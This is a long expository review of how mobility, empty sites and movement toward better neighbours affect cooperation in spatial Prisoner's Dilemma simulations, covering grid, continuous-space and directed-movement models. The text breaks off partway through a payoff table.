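# Mobility and Partner Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma: From Agents on a Grid to Interacting AI Agents

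## The Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid and what counts as escaping defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, although both would do better if neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, and its name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version Alonso, Fernández and Fort give in *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited*, a suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free while the partner serves ten years. If both testify, each serves five years, and if both keep silent, each serves one. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both testify and serve five years each, although they would have served only one if both had kept silent.

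Biologists, economists and physicists have since used the game to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by withholding it. The answer depends partly on who meets whom. In computer simulations where agents sit on a grid and play only with their neighbours, cooperators can survive among defectors indefinitely. In later simulations, some sites were empty and agents could move, and the results range from the collapse of cooperation to every agent cooperating. Understanding these results requires comparing them with a simpler case that has no grid.

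### Why defection wins without a grid

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The conventional values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

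In a single encounter, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever its partner does. The player gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector, where T > R and P > S. Repeated play with the same partner weakens this argument for defection, because a player can then make its cooperation depend on what the partner did before. Most agents in the grid models don't remember past encounters. Each one always cooperates or always defects until it copies another agent.

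Now take a large population in which any two agents are equally likely to meet. Theorists call such a population well-mixed, and Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, treat it as the reference point for judging what any other arrangement does. Let x be the share of cooperators. The average payoffs per encounter are then

- for a cooperator, xR + (1 − x)S;
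- for a defector, xT + (1 − x)P.

When a fraction x of players cooperate, a defector earns on average x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) more than a cooperator. T − R and P − S are both positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so defectors earn more for every x.

When successful behaviour spreads, by reproduction or by imitation, the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common. Szabó and Fáth (2007) give the standard equation for this process in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. The share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x) multiplied by the payoff difference (the cooperator's minus the defector's). That difference is always negative, so x falls to zero from any starting point short of universal cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) point out that one defector is enough to take over even a population made up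 entirely of cooperators. With the conventional payoffs, the average income falls from 3 to 1 as defection spreads, although every agent that switched did so by copying someone who was earning more.

### The strict game and the weak game

Much of the work on grids uses simplified payoffs, with R = 1, P = S = 0, and T above 1, so only T varies. Theorists call this version the weak Prisoner's Dilemma because the strict game requires P to be larger than S.

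Setting P equal to S helps cooperators because it removes the second term, (1 − x)(P − S), from the formula for the defector's lead. That term measures what a cooperator loses by cooperating with a defector when it could have defected too. In the weak game, a cooperator that meets a defector earns nothing, but it would also have earned nothing by defecting, so the lead shrinks to x(T − 1). In a well-mixed population this only slows the cooperators' decline. When they are already rare, their share falls exponentially at a rate of P − S in the strict game, but roughly as 1/((T − 1)t) in the weak game, where t is time. On a grid, setting P equal to S can decide whether any cooperators remain, because a cluster of cooperators always has a border where they meet defectors.

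Results from the weak game carry over to the strict one only to a limited extent. Szabó and Fáth report that making S very slightly negative leaves the patterns on the grid qualitatively the same. Schweitzer and colleagues found a lasting majority of cooperators at T = 1.17 and P = 0.17 (payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and S = 0), but at T = 1.5 and P = 0.33 cooperators survived only in small clusters. When Alonso and colleagues raised P to 0.5 in the ordinary grid model, no cooperators survived with either four or eight neighbours. The value of P is therefore the first thing to check when a study reports that cooperation persists on a grid.

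### Assortment

Defectors win in the well-mixed population because everyone draws partners from the same pool. If cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do, cooperators can earn more than defectors. A simple version of the game shows how much more often they must meet.

Suppose that a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and that a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, which satisfy the strict ordering. Let u be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and v the probability that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns ub − c on average, since it always pays the cost and receives the benefit with probability u. A defector earns vb. The cooperator therefore earns more when

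(u − v) × b > c.

The difference u − v is the assortment of the population. In a well-mixed population, u equals v, so assortment is zero and no benefit is large enough for cooperators to outscore defectors. If cooperators met only cooperators and defectors only defectors, assortment would be 1 and any benefit above the cost would be enough. If b = 3 and c = 1, assortment has to exceed one third. When 70 per cent of cooperators' partners and 30 per cent of defectors' partners cooperate, assortment is 0.4, and cooperators average 1.1 while defectors average 0.9.

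This condition does not depend on the overall amount of cooperation. A population with many cooperators can have zero assortment, and defectors will do very well in it. Anything that changes who meets whom acts through u and v, including a fixed grid, random movement, leaving a bad partner and choosing a good one.

In the weak game, a cooperator earns u and a defector earns Tv, so cooperators earn more when u is more than T times v. The condition now depends on the ratio of u to v instead of their difference. In a well-mixed population u equals v, so defectors still earn more whenever T is above 1.

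### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that a grid alone can produce the assortment. They placed one agent, either a cooperator or a defector, on each site of a square lattice. In every round each agent plays the weak game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. Then every agent simultaneously adopts the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours, which is the simplest form of the imitation rule. The agents don't move or have any memory, and nothing is random after the starting arrangement.

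Nowak and May mostly gave each agent eight neighbours, diagonals included, and often let it play against its own strategy as well, which Szabó and Fáth note is an advantage for cooperators. A plainer version has four neighbours and no self-play. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon (2007), in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, took it as the starting point for their study of moving agents and set T at 1.4. These are the total payoffs an agent can earn there:

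| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A defector earns | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

In every column with at least one cooperating neighbour, the defector earns more, as the game requires, but agents on opposite sides of a border are in different columns. Suppose a straight front separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.4. That cooperator is the highest earner the defector can see, so the defector switches. Every other defector along the front does the same, and the cooperators gain one row per round. Cooperators on the front do not switch, because the cooperators behind them earn 4. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe the general effect,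 which is that cooperators in the interior of a compact cluster escape exploitation.

A lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators, by contrast, spreads defection. It has four cooperating neighbours and earns 5.6, more than any other agent nearby, so all four neighbours copy it. This makes a cross of five defectors. The one at the centre now earns nothing, but each of the other four still has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.2. The cooperators next to them switch too, because 4.2 is more than the 4 earned by cooperators deeper in the cluster. The five defectors become a diamond of thirteen, and then twenty-five.

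The spread slows in the next round. Defectors at the four points of the diamond still earn 4.2 and convert their neighbours, but those along its sides have only two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.8. A cooperator touching the middle of a side keeps cooperating because its defecting neighbours earn 2.8 while its cooperating neighbours earn 4. After that, defection keeps spreading outward at the points, while cooperators begin to retake the flanks, where the defectors' edge has become straight.

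Defection spreads in this example because T, at 1.4, is slightly above 4/3. If T were below 4/3, the four new defectors would earn less than 4, the cooperators around them would copy a higher-earning cooperator instead, and defection would stop at the cross of five. Schweitzer and colleagues worked out such thresholds for the four-neighbour grid in general. For the weak game, their conditions give a stable majority of cooperators when T is below 4/3, and survival in small clusters when T is between 3/2 and 2. Between 4/3 and 3/2, a range that includes 1.4, cooperators persist as a minority whose clusters keep growing and splitting without settling.

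Every T between 4/3 and 3/2, including 1.4, produces the same history from the same start. Cooperators' payoffs are whole numbers and defectors' payoffs are whole multiples of T, so the ranking of two neighbours can change only when T crosses a ratio such as 4/3 or 3/2. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) uses the same reasoning to explain why chaos sets in abruptly on the eight-neighbour grid, which it studied for T between 1.8 and 2.

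The cross of five defectors also shows a limit of the assortment condition. Those defectors earn 3.36 on average, while the cooperators on a large grid average almost 4, yet the number of defectors more than doubles in the next round. In *More Spatial Games*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) made the general point that on a grid the strategy with the higher average payoff can decline steadily to extinction, because success depends on "local relative payoffs". The assortment condition shows which type earns more across the population, but whether that type spreads also depends on whom the agents compare themselves with.

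Whether cooperators survive depends just as much on how faithfully agents copy the best earner. Szabó and Fáth describe a version in which pairs of neighbours update one at a time, and an agent usually but not always copies the one that earned more. With four neighbours and a moderate amount of this noise, cooperators die out once T passes about 1.07, far below 1.4. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, Hauert (2002) tested several update rules across a wide range of payoffs. When agents copied neighbours with a probability proportional to payoff, cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

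Nowak and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. In that case, one number, σ, captures how the population's structure affects a two-strategy game, and cooperators are more common than defectors if σR + S > T + σP. In a well-mixed population, σ is 1. If everyone has k neighbours, and a randomly chosen agent copies one of them with a probability that rises with that neighbour's payoff, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), or 5/3 for four neighbours. With R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, the condition becomes b > 4c. So a fixed grid can favour cooperation even when copying is very noisy, but only if the benefit is more than four times the cost. Cooperators survive at T = 1.4 in large part because all agents update together and never misjudge who did best.

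### Survival, invasion and escape

The claim that mobility sustains cooperation can mean that cooperators survive, that they spread from a small initial number, or that they appear where there were none. Each result requires different starting conditions, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Survival means that cooperation persists from a mixed start, and most simulations test for this, usually with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. Cooperation typically drops at first, because scattered cooperators are easy to exploit, and recovers if some compact clusters of cooperators survive. The initial share of cooperators therefore matters, and an even split is favorable to cooperation. On grids of a million sites, Szabó and Fáth found that repeated runs diverged much more when few of the initial agents were cooperators, because compact groups are then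 rare and the outcome depends on where they happen to be.

Invasion means that a few cooperators spread in a population of defectors. On the full four-neighbour grid at T = 1.4, one or two cooperators cannot invade. A defector that touches a single cooperator earns 1.4, and a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to beat that. Each member of a pair has only one, so it earns 1 and switches to defection after one round. Three cooperators in a row grow into a cross of five, which then stays that size. A two-by-two block keeps growing because each member earns 2 and the defectors beside it earn 1.4, and after one round the four cooperators have become twelve. In the strict game with R = 1 and P = 0, Hauert finds that the corners of such a block expand if T < 2 + 2S, so a sucker's payoff (S) of −0.3 is enough to block the invasion at T = 1.4.

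Schweitzer and colleagues ran the experiment with a three-by-three block of cooperators on a grid of 1,600 sites. At their mildest payoffs, the cooperators became a majority. At a somewhat higher temptation to defect, the block grew and then broke up into shifting fragments. In their harshest run, it grew from nine cooperators to thirteen and then stopped growing. Vainstein and colleagues also treat invasion separately from their main results, which start from an even mix of cooperators and defectors. They show a run in which two cooperators take over a population of moving defectors.

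Escaping defection means that cooperation arises in a population made up only of defectors. Imitation cannot start it, because there is no cooperator to copy. The first cooperators have to come from another source, such as mutation, error, or agents that try out an action for themselves. Even then, escape is slow under the copying rule at T = 1.4, because one or two accidental cooperators vanish in a round and at least three have to appear close together at once.

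Before concluding that a population has escaped defection, we should also check how many cooperators whatever introduces new behaviour would produce by itself. Szabó and Fáth describe a well-mixed population whose agents choose the higher-payoff action with some noise instead of copying one another. The share of cooperators rises from zero towards one half as the noise grows, although defection always has the higher payoff. In a similar model on a grid by Alonso and colleagues, an agent whose most successful neighbour scores below a minimum does the opposite of that neighbour with probability 0.1. Cooperators can then appear among defectors, and at some settings they flourish. But when the minimum is higher than any agent can reach, the share of cooperators settles at about 0.1, the probability of doing the opposite.

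## Random movement on a partly empty grid

Agents on a full grid cannot move, so the simplest way to study movement is to leave some sites empty. Vainstein and colleagues used a partly empty grid of 100 by 100 sites with T = 1.4, and let cooperators and defectors move at random into neighbouring empty sites. A little movement often left more cooperators than no movement. With more movement, cooperators died out in some runs and took over the whole population in others, depending on the density of agents and on whether they copied their neighbours before or after moving.

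### One round in two orders

The simulation starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random positions. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every site has four neighbouring sites. In each round, agents play, imitate and then move. They play the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and copy the best earner as they do on the full grid, except that an empty site gives a payoff of zero. To move, an agent picks one of the four neighbouring sites at random and, if that site is empty, steps there with a probability equal to the mobility. Unlike in directed movement, payoffs and neighbours do not affect which site the agent picks.

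Even at a mobility of 1, agents don't move every round, because the site they pick is often occupied. At a density of 0.7, about three in ten attempts would succeed if the empty sites were evenly scattered. An agent with a mobility of 0.33 would then move about once in ten rounds.

Vainstein and colleagues ran the simulation both in the order play, imitate, move (here called imitate-first) and in the order play, move, imitate (move-first). The order determines whether an agent's payoff from its old site still counts after it moves. In the imitate-first order, agents compare payoffs before they move, then play their new neighbours before comparing again. In the move-first order, an agent's new neighbours compare their payoffs with the one it earned at its old site.

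Suppose two cooperators are side by side with no other neighbours, so each earns 1. One of them then moves next to a defector that earned 0 because all its neighbours were defectors. In the move-first order, the two compare these payoffs immediately, and the defector becomes a cooperator. In the imitate-first order, they play each other before comparing payoffs. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 1.4, so the cooperator becomes a defector.

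Moving first can also help exploited cooperators. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (Sicardi, Fort and colleagues, 2008) explains that a cooperator beside a defector has a low payoff and will switch to defection if it stays. If it moves before comparing payoffs, it may land alone or among agents that earned no more than it did, and go on cooperating. But defectors also carry their payoffs when they move. One that has just exploited a single cooperator arrives with 1.4 and can convert a cooperator that has earned 1 or nothing. Whether moving first helps cooperators overall therefore depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs.

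### Results at T = 1.4

In both orders the share of cooperators falls at first, as it usually does from a random start. What happens afterwards varies with density and mobility:

| Order | Density | Outcome as mobility rises |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-first | 0.7 | Both types survive up to a mobility of about 0.33; above that, only defectors remain |
| Imitate-first | 0.9 | Cooperators survive at every mobility, in falling numbers |
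| Move-first | 0.24 | The final population changes from all defectors to all cooperators |
| Move-first | 0.8 | The share of cooperators falls |

Without movement, about 20 per cent of agents cooperate at a density of 0.7 and about 52 per cent at 0.9. When agents imitate before they move, a mobility of 0.1 produces more cooperators than no movement over a broad range of densities, and their share is then highest at a density of about 0.75. A mobility of 1 produces fewer cooperators than no movement at every density. The threshold of 0.33 is approximate because cooperators die out so slowly near it that Vainstein and colleagues would have needed longer runs to locate it exactly.

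At intermediate densities, the best mobility for cooperation is usually very small but not zero. If the simulation runs long enough, the share of cooperators jumps when mobility rises from zero to even a tiny positive value. Without movement, the grid can freeze permanently in one pattern, whereas rare steps eventually disturb every part of it.

Moving first produces much more cooperation than imitating first. Vainstein and Arenzon (2014, *Spatial social dilemmas*) found that when agents move first and mobility is 1, every agent ends up cooperating at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73. Below that range every agent defects, and above it cooperators and defectors coexist. When agents imitated first, defectors never disappeared at the same temptation.

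Each run starts with half the agents cooperating, so the change at density 0.24 from ending with all defectors to ending with all cooperators is a result about whether cooperation survives. Vainstein and colleagues tested invasion using the move-first order. Two cooperators rarely took over a population of defectors when there was almost no mobility, but they succeeded more often as mobility rose, unless the grid was too crowded for anyone to move.

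No run began with only defectors, so these experiments do not demonstrate escape from universal defection, but they suggest that movement could make it easier. On the full immobile grid at T = 1.4, cooperators can last only if at least three appear close together. With move-first agents and enough empty space, two can be enough, although something other than imitation still has to produce them.

### What the empty sites do

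In *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games* (2001), Vainstein and Arenzon found that even when agents don't move, empty sites can raise the share of cooperators by stopping the fronts along which agents change strategy.

Empty sites can help cooperators by lowering a defector's payoff. At T = 1.4, a lone defector in a full field of cooperators earns 5.6, and defection spreads from it. If two of its four neighbouring sites are empty, it earns only 2.8. The cooperators beside it, with three cooperating neighbours each, earn 3, so the defector switches to cooperation. Gaps can also cut a cluster of cooperators off from defectors. But they lower cooperators' payoffs too, so few members of a cluster with many gaps earn 3 or 4.

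If agents are placed at random on an infinite square grid, a cluster of neighbouring agents spans the whole grid only above a density of about 0.593, the site percolation threshold. Below that density, the population is split into separate islands. Without movement, each island's outcome depends only on the agents it started with, so an island that starts with only cooperators stays cooperative. At very low densities, most agents have no neighbours to copy, so the share of cooperators stays near the initial one half. A high share of cooperators on a sparse grid without movement can therefore mean only that few agents have changed strategy since the start.

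Cooperators also do well only on fairly large islands. Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein (2024), in *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices*, sorted islands by size in a simulation where agents did not move and copying was slightly noisy. At T = 1.01, cooperators filled 98 per cent of the islands that had more than 100 agents but did not span the grid. They filled only 34 per cent of the islands with 3 to 100 agents, and defectors took the rest. At T = 1.06, cooperators filled 26 per cent of the larger islands and 17 per cent of the smaller ones.

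In the imitate-first order, any mobility destroys cooperation at low densities, because wandering defectors eventually reach all the small, isolated groups of cooperators that would be safe if agents stayed still. The minimum density at which cooperators survive rises with mobility, and it seems to approach the percolation threshold as mobility goes to zero.

With the move-first order, by contrast, the all-cooperator range starts at a density of about 0.18, where most groups consist of one or two agents and no cluster comes close to spanning the grid. Vainstein and Arenzon explained this lower limit by counting two kinds of encounter early in the simulation at a mobility of 1. Cooperation gains when a cooperator that had one cooperating neighbour, and so carries a payoff of 1, meets a defector that had none. It loses when a defector that had one cooperating neighbour, and so carries a payoff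 of 1.4, meets a cooperator that had none. Gains outnumber losses only above a density of about 0.18. Larger groups become more common as density rises, and they make pairs of cooperators more stable.

At a density of around 0.73, the process changes because agents now have several neighbours at once. A defector can exploit two or three cooperators and outscore those around it without anyone moving. The population behaves more like one on a full grid, where defection spreads through clusters of cooperators along moving fronts. Fewer empty cells remain to stop those fronts.

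### Growth against evaporation

Random movement both helps and harms cooperators. When agents imitate before they move, we can see both effects at the edge of a cluster.

A defector that moves next to the straight edge of a cooperator cluster earns 1.4 from the one cooperator it touches. That cooperator earns 3, so the defector copies it and joins the cluster, which grows as more defectors arrive. Without movement, gaps would keep many of these defectors away, and the clusters would stay as small as they were when the pattern froze.

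Cooperators at the edge of a cluster also wander off, which Vainstein and Arenzon call evaporation. In the imitate-first order, a cooperator that leaves usually loses the payoff it earned in the cluster, earns nothing from the defectors it meets, and becomes a defector by copying one of them. Higher mobility speeds up evaporation and leaves clusters with ragged edges, where cooperators have fewer cooperating neighbours.

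At a mobility of 0.01, Vainstein and Arenzon found that three encounters account for most of the balance:

- a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 and converts a defector that has one and earns 1.4;
- a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8 and converts a cooperator that has one and earns 1;
- a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.4 and converts a cooperator that has none, typically one that has left its cluster.

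If only these encounters are counted, gains and losses cancel at a density of about 0.56. In the simulation, cooperators began to survive at about 0.59, and rarer kinds of encounter explain the difference. As mobility rises, evaporation increases, so cooperators need a higher density to make up for it.

A little movement increases assortment by helping clusters of cooperators grow, so that cooperators are more likely to meet each other. More movement eventually mixes the population faster than imitation can rebuild the clusters, and assortment falls towards zero, as in a well-mixed population. The order in which agents move and imitate matters most when they do both at similar rates. If they move far more slowly than they imitate, the population resembles an immobile one, and if they move far faster and have room to do so, it approaches the well-mixed case.

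### Does it hold in the strict game?

All these results come from the weak game, which is easier on cooperators. Sicardi and colleagues kept T = 1.4, R = 1 and P = 0 but lowered S below zero, so a cooperator loses payoff each time it meets a defector.

When agents imitate before they move, lowering S has no effect until it reaches −0.2. Below that value, cooperators die out at every density and every positive mobility that Sicardi and colleagues tried. The threshold follows from the payoffs at the edge of a cluster. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 + S, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, which is 2.8 because T is 1.4. The cooperator earns more only if S is above −0.2.

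Cooperation withstands much harsher penalties under the move-first order. At a density of 0.5, the population can still reach full cooperation, or come close to it, with S = −2.5. Lowering S below −3 makes no further difference, because even a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours then scores less than zero if its fourth neighbour defects, and so loses to a defector that has scored zero. Cooperators that touch no defector avoid the penalty and can carry their full payoff into the next encounter.

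The move-first result also remains untested in a stricter game, with P above 0. Sicardi and colleagues, like Vainstein and Arenzon, ran their simulations with P = 0, so two defectors who meet earn no more than they would alone. Under the move-first order, much of the cooperators' success comes from meeting defectors who have earned nothing from one another. With P = 0.5, a defector with two defecting neighbours would earn 1, as much as a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour, and a defector with three would earn 1.5. Raising P to 0.5 eliminated cooperation in simulations by Alonso, Fernández and Fort on a full grid without movement, and it could considerably weaken the move-first result.

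### Noisy copying

Agents in these models always know who earned most. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) compared several update rules on fixed lattices and random networks, and found that network structure had a significant effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when agents always copied the best earner. The baseline against which Vainstein and colleagues measured the benefit of movement therefore depends on the imitation rule.

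*If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) examined partly empty grids without movement. When agents always copied the best earner, the population often froze with less cooperation than it could have supported, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting arrangement. A small chance of copying a worse earner removed most of that dependence and produced a clear best density for cooperation. At temptations that nearly drive cooperators extinct, this density is close to the percolation threshold, where agents are connected enough for cooperation to spread by copying but sparse enough that defectors have trouble invading. The paper gives the square grid's threshold as 0.5 and places the best density slightly above it. However, 0.5 is the threshold for removing links at random, and the study removed sites, for which the threshold is 0.593.

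There is no longer a best density for cooperation if agents don't copy each other. Wang and colleagues also tested agents that choose whichever action would give a higher payoff if their neighbours kept their current actions. Among these agents, cooperation fell steadily as density increased, because each extra neighbour was one more agent to exploit.

The density at which cooperation peaks also depends on the kind of noise in copying. Leivas and colleagues found the peak near 0.59 when agents occasionally copied a worse earner. When agents copied only better earners, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, the peak moved to about 0.85. Under this second rule, gaps and defectors can form structures that prevent some agents from changing, and the population freezes even though copying is random. Brief periods of the noisier rule broke up these structures and produced another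 peak at a lower density. These results are for temptations between 1.01 and 1.06, far below the 1.4 at which Vainstein and colleagues found cooperation.

Random movement may help mainly by disrupting a frozen pattern, and any other disturbance might work as well. Vainstein and Arenzon compare the role of movement in their model to that of noise. Sicardi and colleagues argue that the two are not completely equivalent, citing the Snowdrift game, in which being exploited is better than mutual defection (T > R > S > P). In that game, a full grid often reduces cooperation compared with a well-mixed population, with or without noisy copying, and gaps and random movement often reverse this effect. Because this evidence comes from a different game, it does not show how much of the gain at T = 1.4 in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma would remain if copying were noisy.

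In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found that agents who learned when to copy the best neighbour and when to move hardly cooperated, except at low mobility and densities near 0.593. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) examines agents who carry visible tags and can base their behaviour on them. These agents cooperate more when the empty sites are clustered unevenly, so density alone does not determine the level of cooperation.

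### Movement in open space

A grid limits each agent to four neighbours, and two agents can't occupy the same site. *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* (Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues, 2009) removes both limits by putting 1,000 agents on a continuous plane. Each round, every agent moves at a constant speed in a new random direction and plays the weak game with everyone within a distance of 1. It then picks one of these neighbours at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. As in the imitate-first order, agents don't carry payoffs to their new positions, because payoffs return to zero before the next move.

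Every run with moving agents ended with only cooperators or only defectors, often after the two types had seemed to coexist for a long time. At T = 1.1 and a speed of 0.01, cooperators did best at densities between about 0.9 and 3 agents per unit of area, or roughly three to nine neighbours each. At lower densities, agents were too spread out to form clusters. At higher densities, each agent had so many neighbours that its surroundings resembled a well-mixed population, and by a density of about 7 no run ended in full cooperation.

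Speed had a much simpler effect than mobility has on the grid. At T = 1.1 and a density of 1.3, every run with slow agents ended in full cooperation. The proportion of runs that did so fell as speed increased, reaching zero near a speed of 0.05. Above about 0.1, cooperators never survived at any temptation. These speeds are low, so cooperation in this model requires neighbours who stay together for a long time. An agent that moves 0.05 per round in random directions needs about 400 rounds to drift as far as the distance over which it interacts.

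The all-or-nothing outcomes arise partly because the models treat agents as points that can overlap. *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents* (Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon, 2014) instead models each agent as a hard disk that blocks the others. When the disks cover enough of the plane (about 37 per cent in one set of runs), agents mostly stay near one place, and cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely. With smaller disks, cooperators take over. Cooperators survive only if the network of contacts spans the plane, which gives a cooperator that drifts away from its cluster a good chance of reaching another. Defectors must form a spanning cluster of their own to survive, since isolated groups of them eventually die out, whatever their size.

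Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon also found that some populations of point-like agents ended with only defectors because the populations were small. After the initial fall in cooperation, so few cooperators remained that chance could eliminate them. This happened less often in larger populations. Faster movement still reduced cooperation, and slow movement produced more cooperation than no movement only when agents interacted over short distances.

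Cooperation again peaks at a speed above zero when movement eventually stops changing who meets whom. In *Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2010) had agents copy the best earner and align their direction with their neighbours', as birds in a flock do. Payoffs and strategies did not affect the direction. The population soon split into groups that travelled together, after which each agent kept the same neighbours. With T = 1.15 and an interaction distance of 0.4, cooperation was most common at a speed of 0.01. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short period of mixing helps clusters of cooperators to expand before the groups settle. In the model of Meloni and colleagues, the mixing never ends, so extra speed only reduces cooperation. The two models also use different imitation rules, so the type of movement may not explain the whole difference.

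### Movement without empty sites

Agents can also move on a full grid by swapping positions with their neighbours. *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (Gelimson, Cremer and Frey, 2013) studies random swaps and provides the strongest evidence against a general benefit from random movement. It uses the strict game with a benefit b and a cost c, and separates earning payoffs from reproduction. An agent interacts about five times in an average lifetime, and its success depends on its average payoff over its interactions so far. A more successful agent is more likely to replace a neighbour of the other type.

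Without movement, cooperators on the two-dimensional grid took over if the cost was below about 0.16 of the benefit, and died out if it was higher. Swapping lowered that limit steeply. A couple of swaps per lifetime were enough to threaten cooperation, and movement never helped it. Gelimson and colleagues concluded that spatial structure alone can't explain stable cooperation in most living populations, because most organisms move.

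Their agents also carry past earnings with them, the feature that gives cooperators the advantage in the move-first order, because a cooperator that has spent a long time inside a cluster has a high average payoff and can withstand a few bad encounters. Carrying payoffs is therefore not enough to make random movement beneficial. One likely reason is that a full grid has no gaps. A cooperator that leaves its cluster on a partly empty grid can leave an empty site behind, whereas on a full grid, a cooperator that trades places with a defector at the border puts that defector into the cluster. But the models also differ in their payoffs and in how strategies spread, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

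*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) describes populations spread over a network in which movement alone can promote cooperation, so a full grid does not represent every setting without partner choice. The model uses a public goods game, in which group members share the returns from their contributions, so it does not overturn Gelimson and colleagues' result for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

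## Movement toward better neighbours and away from defectors

Random movement harms cooperators when it carries them out of their clusters. Agents that consider payoffs when they move can avoid much of this harm, because a cooperator with cooperative neighbours has little reason to leave. Helbing and Yu (2009) simulated such agents in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*. They also tested a population that starts with no cooperators, which the experiments on random movement did not do.

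### Test, move, imitate

Helbing and Yu use a partly empty grid of 49 by 49 sites, with payoffs T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0. Because P is above S, this is the strict game, though a mild form of it. Agents act one at a time in random order. On its turn, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It works out what it would earn at each empty site within range M, which is a square of 2M + 1 by 2M + 1 sites centred on its own.
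2. If the best of these sites would pay more than its present one, it moves there, choosing the nearest if several are equally good.
3. It plays its four neighbours and, if the most successful of them earned more than it did, copies that neighbour's strategy.

In most runs M is 5, so the square contains 121 sites. When half the grid is empty, an agent compares about 60 alternatives every time it acts. Helbing and Yu call this "fictitious play" because the agent learns what it would earn without anyone receiving a payoff.

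With these payoffs, a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from a defector or an empty site. It therefore looks for the site with the most cooperating neighbours, regardless of how many defectors are there. A defector earns 1.3 from each cooperator and 0.1 from each defector, so it is drawn to much the same sites. But a cooperator that joins a cluster raises its neighbours' payoffs, which gives them more reason to stay. A defector adds nothing to its cooperating neighbours' payoffs, and some of them copy it or leave.

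Helbing and Yu followed this process in a disc of 481 agents, all cooperators except one defector in the centre. When agents could only imitate, defection spread to the edge of the disc. When they could also move, defection still spread at first, but cooperators within reach of the edge moved out and the disc split into smaller clusters. The defectors ended up on the outside, where they had fewer cooperators as neighbours, and most then copied a cooperator that earned more.

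### Starting with defectors only

To make conditions hard for cooperators, Helbing and Yu added two kinds of noise. In each time step, 5 per cent of agents jump to a random empty site, whatever they would earn there. These agents also choose a new strategy at random, with a 95 per cent chance of defection. Through this noise, about 5 per cent of cooperators become defectors in each step, and 0.25 per cent of defectors become cooperators. If nothing else changed strategies, cooperators would settle at about 5 per cent of the population.

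The escape experiment begins with a disc of defectors. If the disc has 481 agents, like the earlier one, chance creates about one cooperator per step, usually with only defectors nearby. In the run that Helbing and Yu describe in most detail, defection prevailed for almost 20,000 steps. Then a few cooperators appeared close together by chance, their cluster grew, and cooperators soon became a large majority. The wait varied widely over 50 runs, but every run eventually reached a high level of cooperation. More noise often shortened the wait. When noise affected 10 or 20 per cent of agents per step, cooperation often took over in fewer than 200 steps, although the final share of cooperators was lower.

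Cooperation emerges here from universal defection after chance produces the first cooperators. The level of cooperation is far above the 5 per cent that chance alone would maintain, so noise cannot directly account for it.

Movement and imitation are both necessary for cooperation to spread. In runs that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, almost only defectors remained when agents imitated and sometimes changed strategy at random but did not move. When agents moved but did not imitate, their strategies changed only at random, so cooperation could not spread. Defectors then gathered in large clusters, because they earn a little from each other when P is above zero. Movement brings cooperators together in clusters, and imitation leads nearby defectors to copy them.

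### Who copies whom at the edge of a cluster

Whether a cluster grows depends on what agents earn along its edge. With Helbing and Yu's payoffs, an agent with four neighbours earns:

| Neighbours | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperators | 4 | 5.2 |
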